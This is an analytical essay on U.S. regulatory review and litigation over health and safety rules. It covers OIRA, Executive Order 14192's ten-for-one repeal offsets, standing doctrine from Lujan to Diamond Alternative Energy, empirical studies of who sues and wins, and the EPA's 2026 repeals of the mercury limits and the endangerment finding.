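Sunstein defends OIRA in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), drawing on his time running it. He wrote that OIRA spends much of its effort collecting other departments' views and making sure that agencies respond to public comments, and that costs and benefits are not the main issue for most rules. In his experience, meetings with outsiders seldom provided information that written comments had not. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, emphasizes the agencies' incentives. She argues that somebody outside the agency should check its work, because officials who work on one danger all day may overrate it, and an agency that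 writes the analysis of its own rule is tempted to make the rule look good.

Review and analysis have sometimes led to stricter rules. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits on lead in gasoline. The EPA's economists then estimated that the health benefits of removing lead were several times the cost, and in 1985 the agency ordered a cut of about 90%. In 2001 Graham sent the Food and Drug Administration a letter encouraging it to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, and the agency issued the rule in 2003.

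These examples show that cost-benefit analysis does not always favor industry, but they do not rebut Bagley and Revesz's point about procedure, because OIRA can encourage an agency to act but can block only the rules the agency submits. Sunstein's account is valuable because he saw the discussions, though he was also describing his own office. Dudley is right that agencies need an outside check, and that check could examine inaction and repeals as closely as new rules.

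### Ten rules out for each one in

Executive Order 14192 moves further from balancing costs against benefits. Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), agencies repealing a rule may not subtract the loss of an effect from the savings if they have traditionally treated that effect as a benefit of regulating. For example, if a safety rule reduces hospital bills, an agency repealing it counts companies' savings in full but leaves out the extra hospital bills.

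In the machine-guard example, the new rule costs $60 million a year and prevents 8 deaths, each valued at $13 million. To offset that cost, the agency repeals ten older rules that together cost $60 million and prevent 6 deaths.

| Invented example, per year | Costs | Value of deaths prevented | Net effect on society | What Order 14192 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machine-guard rule | up $60 million | up $104 million | gain of $44 million | $60 million of new costs |
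| Repeal of ten older rules | down $60 million | down $78 million | loss of $18 million | $60 million of savings |

The order could block a rule that would leave society $44 million better off unless the agency also makes repeals that reduce the gain to $26 million. Under Clark's guidance, Order 12866 still applies, so agencies must weigh lost benefits before they repeal anything. On these figures, the repeals should fail that test. This safeguard is weaker if an agency does not put a value on the benefits, as the EPA decided not to do for some health effects in 2026.

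The requirement is less rigid than "ten for one" sounds. Only significant new rules that impose costs need offsets, while even small repeals count toward the ten. Agencies can save repeals to count in later years. In an emergency, or to meet a deadline set by Congress or a court, an agency can issue a rule first, but it usually has to find the offsets afterwards. If a statute forbids the agency to consider cost, as with soot, the agency must still obey the statute and will generally have to cut costs under other laws. If a court's final decision vacates a rule issued before January 20, 2025, OIRA may let the agency count it as one of the ten, so an industry lawsuit against one safety rule could make it easier for the agency to issue another.

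People who benefit from regulation have struggled to challenge this kind of order. In 2017 the consumer group Public Citizen, an environmental group and a union sued over Trump's first version, which required two repeals for each new rule. A federal judge ended the case in 2019 for lack of standing, because the groups had not proved that the order had harmed their members by delaying a particular rule.

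In July 2026 the administration published a regulatory plan that targeted 702 rules, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save $1.5T*. The projected savings were $1.5 trillion, compared with $211.8 billion the year before. Under the order's accounting, such a total includes the costs that companies and others would avoid but leaves out the protection that the public would lose, so it cannot show on its own whether the repeals would do more good than harm. If OIRA used its usual method, which treats savings as permanent and discounts them at 7%, $1.5 trillion works out to $105 billion a year. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the repeals would do more harm than good if the rules prevented more than about 7,400 deaths a year, even before counting injuries or other benefits. Many of the 702 rules have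 nothing to do with safety, so the number of deaths they actually prevent may be far lower.

OIRA also reviews repeals faster. OMB's October 2025 memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, set a presumptive limit of 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. The limit for new safety rules is still 90 days. Agencies may also presume that a repeal does not require the consultations with states and tribes that other orders call for. Arnold & Porter warned in *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) that the changes could particularly hurt small businesses, tribal governments and others without the resources to monitor agencies closely.

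Moving quickly can cause legal problems later. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that courts were already repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals. The memo urges agencies to prepare a robust cost-benefit analysis of their repeals, partly to defend against lawsuits.

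## Who sues over safety rules, and who wins

The consumer group Public Citizen sued twice over tire-pressure warning systems. In 2000, after a series of fatal tire failures, Congress required new cars to warn drivers about badly underinflated tires. OIRA returned NHTSA's first draft of the standard, and in 2002 the agency issued a version that let carmakers choose a cheaper system, which would miss some underinflated tires. A federal appeals court struck down that option in 2003, partly because the agency's own cost-benefit analysis showed that a better system was more cost-effective. NHTSA then wrote a new standard, which Public Citizen challenged as still too weak. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit dismissed that case for lack of standing, which a carmaker objecting to the system's cost would have had little trouble showing.

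### Why firms reach court more easily

The obstacle to suing for stricter regulation comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The government had decided that federal agencies need not consult wildlife officials about projects they fund abroad. Two members of an environmental group said that such projects threatened crocodiles in Egypt and elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. They had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to return. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, held that they lacked standing because they had no definite plans to go back. He added that a person whom the government directly regulates will ordinarily have standing, but that someone who objects to how it regulates others will find standing much harder to prove, because the injury depends on what those others do next.

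In the second tire case, Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, applied this reasoning to risk. He wrote in 2007 that Public Citizen had to show both that the standard substantially increased its members' risk of harm and that the resulting probability of harm was substantial. The group submitted crash statistics, but the court found them inadequate in 2008.

Many safety rules would fail that test because they reduce a small risk for many people. Suppose a car-safety rule would prevent 340 deaths a year in a population of 340 million. If the agency drops the rule, each person's annual risk of death is one in a million higher, and a consumer group with 100,000 members would have, on average, one more death among them every ten years. Now suppose the rule would cost 15 manufacturers $300 million a year. They would pay an average of $20 million each, and each could prove its cost with a sworn statement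 from its finance department. If each life saved is valued at $13 million, the rule's benefits are nearly 15 times its costs, but the manufacturers can get into court more easily.

The D.C. Circuit has sometimes been more generous. In 2006 it allowed an environmental group to challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, after the group showed a lifetime skin-cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more would probably get skin cancer. Suits over local pollution are even easier to bring, because a group can name members who live near the plant.

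In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion. They had sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for loosening its conditions on mifepristone, an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) summarizes the holding as requiring anyone who challenges the regulation of others to show that those others will react in predictable ways that injure the challenger. Kavanaugh, by now a justice, gave the example of an emergency-room doctor, who cannot sue the government for raising a speed limit even if she expects more patients as a result. An organization also cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy, an argument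 many advocacy groups had relied on. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Access to Mifepristone Still Standing for Now, but Questions Remain* described a growing line of cases that leave unregulated parties only a "narrow window".

The usual defense of limits on who can sue is that the people most directly affected should decide whether to fight a government action. That makes sense in the mifepristone case, since patients and prescribers might not have wanted help from the doctors who sued. It is less persuasive when a rule protects everybody a little, because then nobody may be affected directly enough to sue.

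A year later, in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers sue over rules that did not regulate them. The EPA had approved California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles and fewer gasoline ones, and the producers expected to sell less fuel as a result. The D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing because they had not proved that carmakers would change course if the rules disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two, with Kavanaugh again writing for the majority. *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing for Regulatory Challenges in Diamond Alternative Energy* (Pilchen and Bunger, 2025) reports that judges may make "predictable, commonsense inferences" about how regulated companies will behave.

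The justices declined the fuel producers' request for a broad categorical rule, according to Farah and Clark's *Supreme Court green-lights suit against California waiver authority* (2025). It is also unclear how far the ruling's reasoning extends to companies further removed from the regulation, and Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) advises such companies to put evidence of the effect on them into the record. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected, in a dissent that Dewey's *Quick Take* (2025) calls sharp, that the case would feed a perception that the Court treats moneyed interests better than ordinary citizens.

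The 2024 and 2025 decisions formally apply the same test, and safety groups can use *Diamond* too. If an agency stops requiring a costly safety device, common sense suggests that some manufacturers will leave it out. But a safety group must still show that its own members are likely to be among those injured. A fuel producer does not have that problem, because a fall in gasoline sales predictably affects the whole industry.

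Firms sometimes fail to establish standing, as the chemical associations did in the 2026 asbestos case. But an association can usually avoid this by filing sworn statements from one or two members the rule hurts.

Critics of judicial review often claim that firms sue over safety rules more often than the people the rules protect do, that firms win more often, and that agencies weaken rules in advance for fear of a lawsuit. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

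### How many rules end up in court

Most major rules are never challenged in court. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, checks all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration for lawsuits. Opponents sued over 397 of them, leaving about 79% unchallenged. Earlier researchers had mostly started with court opinions, which don't show how many rules went unchallenged. The challenge rate rose from 16.8% for the Clinton administration's rules to 28.0% for those of Trump's first term.

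The rate also depends on the agency. Opponents challenged 18% of the major rules from the Department of Health and Human Services, many of which set Medicare payments, but 76% of those from the EPA. In the 1980s a former head of the EPA said that about 80% of its decisions ended up in court, and scholars repeated the number until one of them, Cary Coglianese, found that no data supported it. The number is far too high for EPA rules in general, but it now looks about right for the agency's most expensive rules.

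Courts had issued at least one opinion on 320 of the challenged rules, and 49% of those survived completely. Judges found fault with all or part of the other roughly 160 rules, or 9% of the original 1,870. The share of litigated rules that survived intact fell from 63% for the Clinton administration to 31% for Trump's first term. Some of that decline reflects failed attempts to loosen regulation, which *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) examined as part of a larger record. By early 2025, about 40% of the Biden administration's litigated rules had survived intact.

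These rates depend on how one counts a partial defeat. Only 36% of the EPA's litigated rules survived completely, but the figure rises to 62% if one also counts mixed results that left the rule in force.

Challengers have also changed where they sue. They filed more than half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules in the D.C. Circuit, but only 12% of those to Trump's. Almost 40% of the challenges to Biden's rules began in the Fifth Circuit or one of its district courts, where a judge vacated the merger form. Yet Dimenstein and colleagues found that judges appointed by Republican presidents upheld major rules as often as judges appointed by Democrats. Appointees of Obama and Trump were both less likely to side with an agency than those of Clinton and the first President Bush.

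### Which industries sue

The counts of major rules combine suits by companies, states and advocacy groups. To find out when companies sue, Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched federal dockets for industry suits against eleven health and safety regulators. A docket lists every case filed, including those that settle before a judge writes an opinion. Parrillo paired each agency with the main industry it regulates, or in one case with two industries, and counted suits against restrictions meant to protect health or safety:

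| Industry and regulator | Suits by trade associations, 2013–2021 | Suits by individual companies, 2013–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry processors, Food Safety and Inspection Service | none | none |
| Drugmakers, FDA | none | 17 companies sued, only 4 of them among the 200 largest |
| Carmakers, NHTSA | none | none |
| Airlines, Federal Aviation Administration | none | none |
| Makers of children's products, Consumer Product Safety Commission | none | none |
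| Nuclear plant operators, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1, on a minor issue | none |
| Employers in general, OSHA | more than 25 | about 100, mostly by small companies |
| Coal mines, Mine Safety and Health Administration | 2 | 8 of the 15 largest companies sued |
| Power companies, EPA | 22 | 9 of the 20 largest investor-owned utilities sued |
| Trucking companies, Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 4 | 17 |
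| Hospitals, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | none found in a sample | none found in a sample |
| Nursing homes, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | 1 | at least 3 of the 10 largest chains sued, plus at least 20 other suits |

The first six industries rarely sue, and the next four often do. Parrillo treats the findings for the last two as preliminary because the Medicare agency may be more a payer than a regulator. The pattern is long-standing. Less exhaustive searches, some reaching back to the 1980s, found very few additional suits by the first six industries, while the main coal association challenged eleven rules or policies between 1989 and 2013.

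Parrillo finds that companies rarely sue when two conditions are both met. First, the company expects the agency to keep making important decisions about its business for years, so it wants the agency's goodwill. Second, the company's economic interests match the agency's mission, usually because the rule protects the industry's own customers.

Meat processors deal so closely with their regulator that they have much to lose from a feud with it. Government inspectors must examine every animal before and after slaughter, and they visit every processing plant daily. The inspection service has more field staff than plants. A lawyer for the industry compared the arrangement to driving with the sheriff in the back seat, ready to pass a speeding ticket over your shoulder.

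But a close relationship with regulators cannot be the whole explanation. Coal companies deal with mine inspectors constantly, and power companies with the EPA nearly as much, yet both industries sue. Mine-safety rules protect employees and air-pollution rules protect strangers, and the companies bear only part of the cost when those people are hurt. An airline, by contrast, loses passengers if the public thinks its planes are unsafe. Industries that seldom sue over customer safety also go to court over other matters. Carmakers challenge fuel-economy rules, and drugmakers fight over which of them may sell a drug whose safety is not in dispute.

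An industry may have several reasons not to sue a regulator that protects its customers. Suing may frighten buyers, and the agency can exploit that risk by threatening bad publicity. A strict regulator can also help the industry, because its approval reassures the public. Explanations less flattering to the agency are that companies may get what they want by quietly lobbying Congress, or that the agency may trust them so much that it asks for little. Parrillo argues that such leniency cannot fully explain the pattern, because each of the six agencies has at times pressed its industry hard without being sued.

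A lack of lawsuits can mean that the agency is powerful. Since 1979, no drugmaker has gone to court to challenge the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug. The FDA also writes relatively few rules, because companies that need its approval tend to follow its suggestions. Makers of children's products almost always agree to "voluntary" recalls, so the product safety commission hardly ever issues an order that a company could challenge in court.

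Industries have challenged rules on escape routes in mines, electrocution and falls from buildings, where the danger is obvious. These challenges count against one rival explanation, that companies don't bother to sue over such rules because judges hesitate to cancel a rule if people might obviously die as a result.

Parrillo presents the theory as an interpretation for others to test. It needs testing because there are only twelve pairings, and some fit only with an extra explanation. Nuclear operators' interests match their regulator's because an accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry. Nursing homes sue fairly often even though the rules protect their own residents, which Parrillo attributes to families choosing a home mostly by location and having little ability to judge the care. These explanations are plausible, but a theory is hard to disprove when its exceptions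 can be explained this way. In the theory's favor, the pattern held for the product safety commission, which Parrillo added late in the project as a test.

The window-cord case suggests that both conditions matter. Manufacturers sued even though the rule protected their customers' children, which should have aligned their interests with the commission's to some extent. Parrillo notes that the commission has a closer relationship with the children's product industry than with any other, so blind makers probably depend less on its goodwill than toy companies do.

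Firms sue more often than safety groups over many rules, but this pattern does not hold across all of health and safety. It fits rules for employers, mines and power companies well. For cars or medicines, the more common complaint in court may be that the regulator did too little.

### Who wins

The evidence that firms win more often is much weaker. In a 2017 study summarized by Carrigan and colleagues, Bull and Ellig reviewed major appellate cases about agencies' economic analysis. Courts rejected the challenge in 57% of the cases. Of the decisions that struck down an agency's action, 44% suggested that the agency had regulated too much in light of the analysis, and 56% suggested too little.

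Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, examined 38 appellate decisions and found a similar balance. Judges faulted some part of the agency's analysis in fewer than half. At least eight of those cases were brought by consumer groups, environmental groups or states that wanted stronger protection. In one, Public Citizen won a 2004 challenge to the truck-hours rule, which the agency had written without considering drivers' health.

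Both sides have also used an agency's own figures against it in court. Public Citizen did so in the first tire case. In 2012 tobacco companies defeated a rule requiring graphic warnings on cigarette packs, and the court noted that the FDA, in its impact analysis, could not rule out the possibility that the warnings would have no effect on smoking.

Cecot and Viscusi conclude that judges vary in how strictly they review economic analysis but generally understand it, and they see no evidence of courts exceeding their authority. That conclusion is generous, given that the sample includes *Business Roundtable* and the 1991 asbestos case. They acknowledge that the sample is incomplete, so the balance between winners could differ in a full count.

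Win rates alone cannot show whether judges are biased, because challengers choose their cases. An environmental group that can afford only a few lawsuits will pick the ones it expects to win. A company may sue with a poor chance of success if the case could delay an expensive rule for two years. Even if judges treated both sides equally, the group would win a larger share of its cases than the company. Judges could therefore favor companies even if both sides won equally often, and a high win rate for environmental groups does not prove that judges favor those groups.

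It is also uncertain how much the end of *Chevron* deference will change these results. *Deference Realities* (2026) cautions that the relationship between deference law and agencies' success in court is unclear, and that deference law may not affect outcomes at all.

### Whether better analysis helps the agency

Carrigan and colleagues tested whether better economic analysis protects a rule in court, as it should if courts strike down rules for weak analysis. They used their 126 expensive rules and the quality scores of the impact analyses. Courts had overturned at least part of 23 of the rules, or 18%. The quality of the analysis on its own made no detectable difference to whether a rule was overturned.

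The quality of the analysis did matter when the agency had explained how it used the analysis in its decision. For those rules, each extra point of quality on a 20-point scale was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point drop in the chance that a court would overturn part of the rule. An improvement of one standard deviation, just under three points, was associated with a 10.5-percentage-point drop. When the analysis was very poor, scoring 5 or less, a rule was more vulnerable if the agency explained how it had used the analysis than if it gave no explanation.

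This fits the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the lead-paint case. But 23 overturned rules are few for a statistical model with more than twenty other variables. The study also counts unchallenged rules as having survived, so it does not separate the chance that someone sues from the chance that the agency loses. A good analysis might protect a rule by discouraging lawsuits, but officials Ellig interviewed for another study doubted that. Most said the likelihood of a suit depends mainly on how costly and controversial the rule is.

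The study also found no robust evidence that quality matters more when a statute requires attention to economic factors. This is surprising because the statute seemed decisive in the SEC cases. The SEC's record may be unusual, or the sample may be too small to show the effect.

### What a victory is worth

The two sides may also want different things from a lawsuit. A firm that gets a rule canceled no longer has to comply, but a safety group that gets a weak rule canceled still needs the agency to write a stronger one.

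Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building, brick making and cement. Courts reached a judgment on only seven of them, or 8%. Environmental groups brought six of the seven cases and won all but one. In two of those wins, both from 2007, panels with a majority of Republican appointees accused the EPA of ignoring both the statute and the court's earlier decisions.

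Five of the rules went back to the EPA to be fixed. When Wagner checked, the agency had fixed only the cement rule, which took ten years. The first revision drew more than 1,700 comments and three petitions against it. The EPA withdrew most of that revision and tried again, drawing another 3,000 comments. It seems to have done very little about most of the other rules.

The delay could leave the public worse off than if nobody had sued. The court had vacated three of the rules, so no federal limit applied to those industries in the meantime, although state permits could fill some of the gap. The brick industry did not get a new federal rule until 2015, eight years after the environmentalists won. In the one case that industry brought, plastics manufacturers objected to the cost of a monitoring requirement, and the court suspended the standard for the companies that had sued. Seven years later,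 the EPA had no date for a replacement and the suspension was still in effect.

An environmental group can ask the court to leave a weak rule in place while the agency fixes it, as one did in the cement case. That avoids a period without the rule but removes much of the pressure on the agency to finish. Suits over missed deadlines are more dependable. Environmental groups filed them for over 70% of the air-toxics rules, and every one led to a court-approved schedule. Such a suit cannot make the rule stronger, but it costs little to bring because the group only has to show that Congress set a date and the agency missed it.

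### The threat of a lawsuit

Power companies often sue the EPA, yet industry took only one of these 90 rules to judgment. These findings differ partly because Parrillo counted every suit filed, including those that settled, while Wagner counted final judgments. Industry filed lawsuits or petitions for reconsideration against 20% of the air-toxics rules and public interest groups against 14%, and most of these challenges ended without a judgment. The cement industry, for instance, obtained a settlement that covered 24 changes to its rule.

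Wagner suggests another reason, which is that companies had already won most of what they wanted before the rules became final. The imbalance in who took part was enormous:

| Average per air-toxics rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts with the EPA before it published a proposal | 83 | about 1 |
| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2 |
| Later changes in that side's favor | 11 that weakened the rule | 2 that strengthened it |

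Public interest groups filed no comments on more than half of the rules. A lawyer for one group told Wagner that the group lacked the money to comment, and that its silence did not mean it was satisfied. A challenger generally cannot raise an objection in court unless somebody raised it during the comment period, so a group that doesn't comment may also lose the right to sue.

Wagner argues that judicial review can give industries more influence over their regulators, although judges expanded it in the 1970s partly to stop industries from capturing those regulators. An agency wants to finish its rule, and a lawsuit would add about two years and a risk of defeat. Each detailed comment is a possible argument in court, so if industry files 35 comments and public interest groups file two, the agency's safest course is to satisfy industry.

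The EPA weakened rules more when more companies commented, by about one change for every two industry commenters. Comments from public interest groups had no such relationship with changes that strengthened rules. The EPA also weakened rules at about the same rate under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, so the pattern was not simply a product of one administration's politics.

But the same data would appear even if lawsuits had no effect. Companies know their own factories, and some of their comments must have corrected real mistakes. A badly drafted proposal would attract more comments and need more changes. Companies can also pressure an agency through Congress or meetings at OIRA. Wagner treated every change that relaxed a rule as a win for industry and did not measure its importance, so eleven changes might be mostly technical, or one of them might have made the rule ineffective.

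Research on delay is another reason for caution. Carrigan and colleagues report that statistical studies have generally not found ossification, the lawyers' term for agencies writing fewer rules or taking much longer over them. One might expect such a slowdown if agencies greatly feared the courts. Its absence does not refute Wagner, because an agency could keep writing rules at the usual pace and make each one weaker. Wagner's sample could not show a slowdown anyway, since Congress had set deadlines for all 90 rules.

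Bull and Ellig (2018) come closest to isolating the effect of the courts, which would require comparing similar rules that differ in whether judges can review the agency's analysis. They found that agencies were more likely to produce good economic analysis, and to use it, when Congress specified the economic factors to consider and let courts review the quality of the work. This is some evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit changes what agencies do. But the finding does not show whether the rules became weaker, because careful analysis can justify a strict rule as well as a lenient one.

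## The same duties used against deregulation

Since the seatbelt case, an agency that loosens a safety rule has had to justify the change as carefully as it would a new rule. States and consumer groups have used this duty to defeat repeals, delays and weak standards, often by showing that the agency had counted companies' savings but left out the public's losses.

### Tired truck drivers

In 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) rewrote the limits on truck drivers' hours. The new rule gave drivers 10 hours off between shifts instead of 8. But it also let them drive 11 hours per shift instead of 10 and reset their weekly total with a 34-hour break. Public Citizen and other safety groups sued.

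The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004). Congress had told the agency to make sure that driving did not damage drivers' health, and the agency had not considered their health at all. That was enough to decide the case, but the judges also criticized the cost-benefit analysis behind the eleventh hour of driving. FMCSA had left the effect of long driving hours on crash risk out of its model because the size of the effect was uncertain, and the judges said that this uncertainty did not justify ignoring the effect.

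The victory did not reduce permitted driving time. Congress kept the rule in force while the agency revised it, and the 2005 version still allowed 11 hours. Public Citizen won again in 2007, because FMCSA had not let the public comment on its new method of modeling fatigue. The agency then readopted the 11-hour limit with a fuller explanation, and that limit remains in force.

### Carbon at zero

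In 2006 NHTSA set fuel-economy standards for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. The standards were slightly stricter than the old ones, but several states and environmental groups thought they were too weak. NHTSA had tightened them until any further improvement would cost more than the benefits it counted, so leaving out a benefit made the standards weaker. Suppose the next improvement cost $500 per truck and saved $450 in fuel. NHTSA would reject it, although counting $80 of avoided climate damage would have raised the benefits above the cost.

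NHTSA assigned no dollar value to reducing carbon dioxide emissions because published estimates varied too widely. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency's lawyers argued that it had assigned no value rather than a value of zero, but the court saw no difference. The agency had assigned dollar values to other uncertain effects, such as traffic congestion and energy security.

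The court told NHTSA to write new standards as quickly as possible. The agency could not abandon the rulemaking, because Congress requires a fuel-economy standard for every model year. In 2010 a group of federal agencies agreed on a central value of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide to use in such analyses. President Trump has since disbanded the group and withdrawn its guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

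### Methane from public land

The third case involved a full repeal. In 2016 the Interior Department limited the leaking and burning of natural gas at wells on public land. It estimated benefits of $209 million to $403 million a year, including the value of the gas companies would save. Much of the rest came from lower emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas.

Two years later, under President Trump, the department repealed most of the rule. To make the repeal look worthwhile, it recalculated the climate damage, counting only harm inside the United States. In July 2020 a federal judge in California vacated the repeal. As Davis Noll recounts, the judge found that the new estimate left out how damage abroad spills over into the United States, and that economists had "soundly rejected" it.

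The judge gave the department 90 days before the 2016 rule returned. Within that time, a federal judge in Wyoming, ruling on an older challenge by states and industry, struck down most of the rule, so the groups that had defeated the repeal got very little of it back. The Wyoming judge held that the department had exceeded its authority, and also faulted it for failing to consider domestic costs and benefits separately. The department had lost the repeal case for counting only domestic harm.

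### How often the first Trump administration lost

These are selected cases, but Davis Noll's broader study covers 278 challenges to the first Trump administration's agency actions that had reached a result by January 20, 2021. The administration won 65 of them, or 23%. It won 13 of the 79 cases about deregulation, or 16%. Earlier studies had found that agencies usually win about 70% of the time. At the time of the study, Davis Noll was litigation director at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University center that favors cost-benefit analysis and has criticized many of the repeals.

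The definition of a loss was fairly broad and included cases in which the agency dropped its action after someone sued, even if no judge had ruled. Without those cases, the administration's success rate rises to 26%. Defeats still under appeal also counted as losses. When a court upheld part of a rule and struck down the rest, Davis Noll judged which side had won on the main point.

The study counted suits that courts dismissed for lack of standing, or for similar reasons, as neither wins nor losses. Earlier researchers usually left them out too, so this does not explain the gap between 23% and 70%, but it does mean that the study overstates how often groups that sue get what they want. Davis Noll also found some cases through press releases from Democratic state attorneys general and an advocacy group, who are more likely to announce victories than defeats, though searches of legal databases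 and other trackers should have caught many of the cases that the press releases missed.

Judges' politics explain part of the result. The administration won 16% of its cases before judges appointed by Democratic presidents and 45% before Republican appointees. But even 45% is a low win rate for an administration before its own party's appointees.

Only roughly one in ten of the administration's losses involved a failure to deal properly with costs and benefits, and some of those had nothing to do with safety. Courts ruled against agencies on their legal authority 117 times, on their reasoning 78 times and on their failure to take public comments 26 times, with some cases counted more than once. Slightly over a quarter of the 78 cases, or about 20, involved the treatment of costs and benefits.

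Many of the administration's early defeats were over delays to rules, and it successfully defended only 6% of those delays. In 2017 a judge rejected the Interior Department's postponement of the methane rule because the department had looked at "only one side of the scales," counting what companies would save by waiting but not the extra pollution. A year later the D.C. Circuit vacated EPA's delay of rules on preventing accidents at chemical plants, partly because the agency had not adequately addressed the benefits the public would lose.

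Agencies then began to estimate the lost benefits but changed the method so that the estimates came out smaller, as in the methane repeal. This approach was harder to challenge, and it sometimes succeeded. In 2020 a court upheld the repeal of a rule on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, and accepted that the Interior Department could give more weight to saving money.

A good analysis can also protect a rule without a lawsuit. In 2015, the EPA estimated that cleaner wood-burning heaters would bring net benefits of $3 billion to $7 billion. The Trump administration twice proposed to delay parts of that rule but never finished doing so. Davis Noll attributes this to the difficulty of justifying so much harm. If that is right, fear of the courts can restrain deregulation too, though one example is weak evidence.

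### Clean air without a price

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that it prevents by reducing soot and ozone. It announced the change in a rule on new gas turbines, which generate electricity at many power plants. The agency will still estimate emissions. It predicted that the turbine rule would cut nitrogen oxides by up to 296 tons in 2032, but it did not put a dollar value on the health gains.

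The EPA said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It plans to look for better ways to describe the uncertainty and to have outside experts review them. The complaint has some basis. For example, the agency's estimate of the deaths prevented by the 2012 mercury limits covered a wide range. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) agrees that the EPA used to exaggerate the benefits of reducing soot, but argues that the agency should not leave them out of its analysis altogether.

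When estimates of health benefits vary widely, the EPA should publish the whole range. Omitting it leaves an analysis that puts a dollar value on costs but not on health benefits, which is close to what the courts rejected in the truck and fuel-economy cases. McCarthy, in *The EPA's New Regulatory Framework*, gives further reasons to think the change unlawful. The EPA spent only four pages explaining why it was abandoning decades of practice. The health effects of soot and ozone are among the easiest benefits of clean air to measure. The change may also conflict with the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which President Trump restored.

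Even so, the turbine rule would be a poor test case. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base turbine limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account. The D.C. Circuit held in 1973 that the agency need not weigh the cost of such standards against the value of cleaner air. The EPA did its economic analysis only to satisfy an executive order and did not use it to choose the limits. A challenger would have a stronger case against a rule that the EPA justifies by the money it saves.

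### The mercury limits

The EPA's next repeal may provide such a case. In February 2026 it canceled the stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants that it had adopted in 2024, leaving the 2012 limits in place. It estimated that the repeal would save $69 million to $78 million a year, and it assigned no dollar value to any health effects.

The EPA argues that a rule on toxic pollutants should be judged by its effect on those pollutants, and that reductions in soot should not drive the decision. *Michigan v. EPA* left that question open. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) predicts that courts will ask why the agency counted the savings in full but not the health benefits, which it already had tools to estimate.

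The EPA might have been able to justify repeal without leaving anything out of its analysis. Its 2024 analysis, which included soot and climate effects, had put the measured benefits of the stricter limits at about half their cost. The agency had justified the limits partly by benefits it could not express in dollars, such as better monitoring and less exposure to toxic metals for people living near the plants. To support repeal with a complete analysis, it would have had to explain why it now gave those benefits less weight. Instead, it put no dollar value on any health effects, which made the repeal easier to challenge.

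Environmental and health groups petitioned the D.C. Circuit on March 30, and a group of states followed a day later. The court combined the cases. By late June neither side had filed substantial briefs on whether the repeal was lawful.

### The endangerment finding

In 2009, the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit emissions once it makes such a finding. On February 12, 2026, in the largest repeal of the year, the EPA revoked the finding and all its greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks.

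The EPA's reasons were mainly legal. It now reads "air pollution" in the Act to mean pollution with local or regional effects, which would exclude greenhouse gases. It also argues that it should have considered the cost of regulating before it made the finding, and that American vehicles add too little to global warming to justify limits. In the draft, the EPA also disputed climate science, but it dropped that argument from the final version.

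President Trump said the repeal would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in costs. The EPA's own analysis also lists almost $1.5 trillion in new costs through 2055, mostly for fuel, repairs and maintenance, as Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, reported. Neither total includes damage to the climate or to people's health. The agency ran the calculation four ways:

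| Oil price | Fuel costs counted | Net result of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| About $75 a barrel, the government's standard forecast | Whole life of the vehicle | Loss of $180 billion |
| $47 a barrel | Whole life of the vehicle | Gain of about $250 billion |
| About $75 a barrel | First 2½ years | Gain of about $790 billion |
| $47 a barrel | First 2½ years | Gain of nearly $920 billion |

So three of the four versions show net benefits from repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the analyses for the 2024 standards showed net benefits from regulating, but that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

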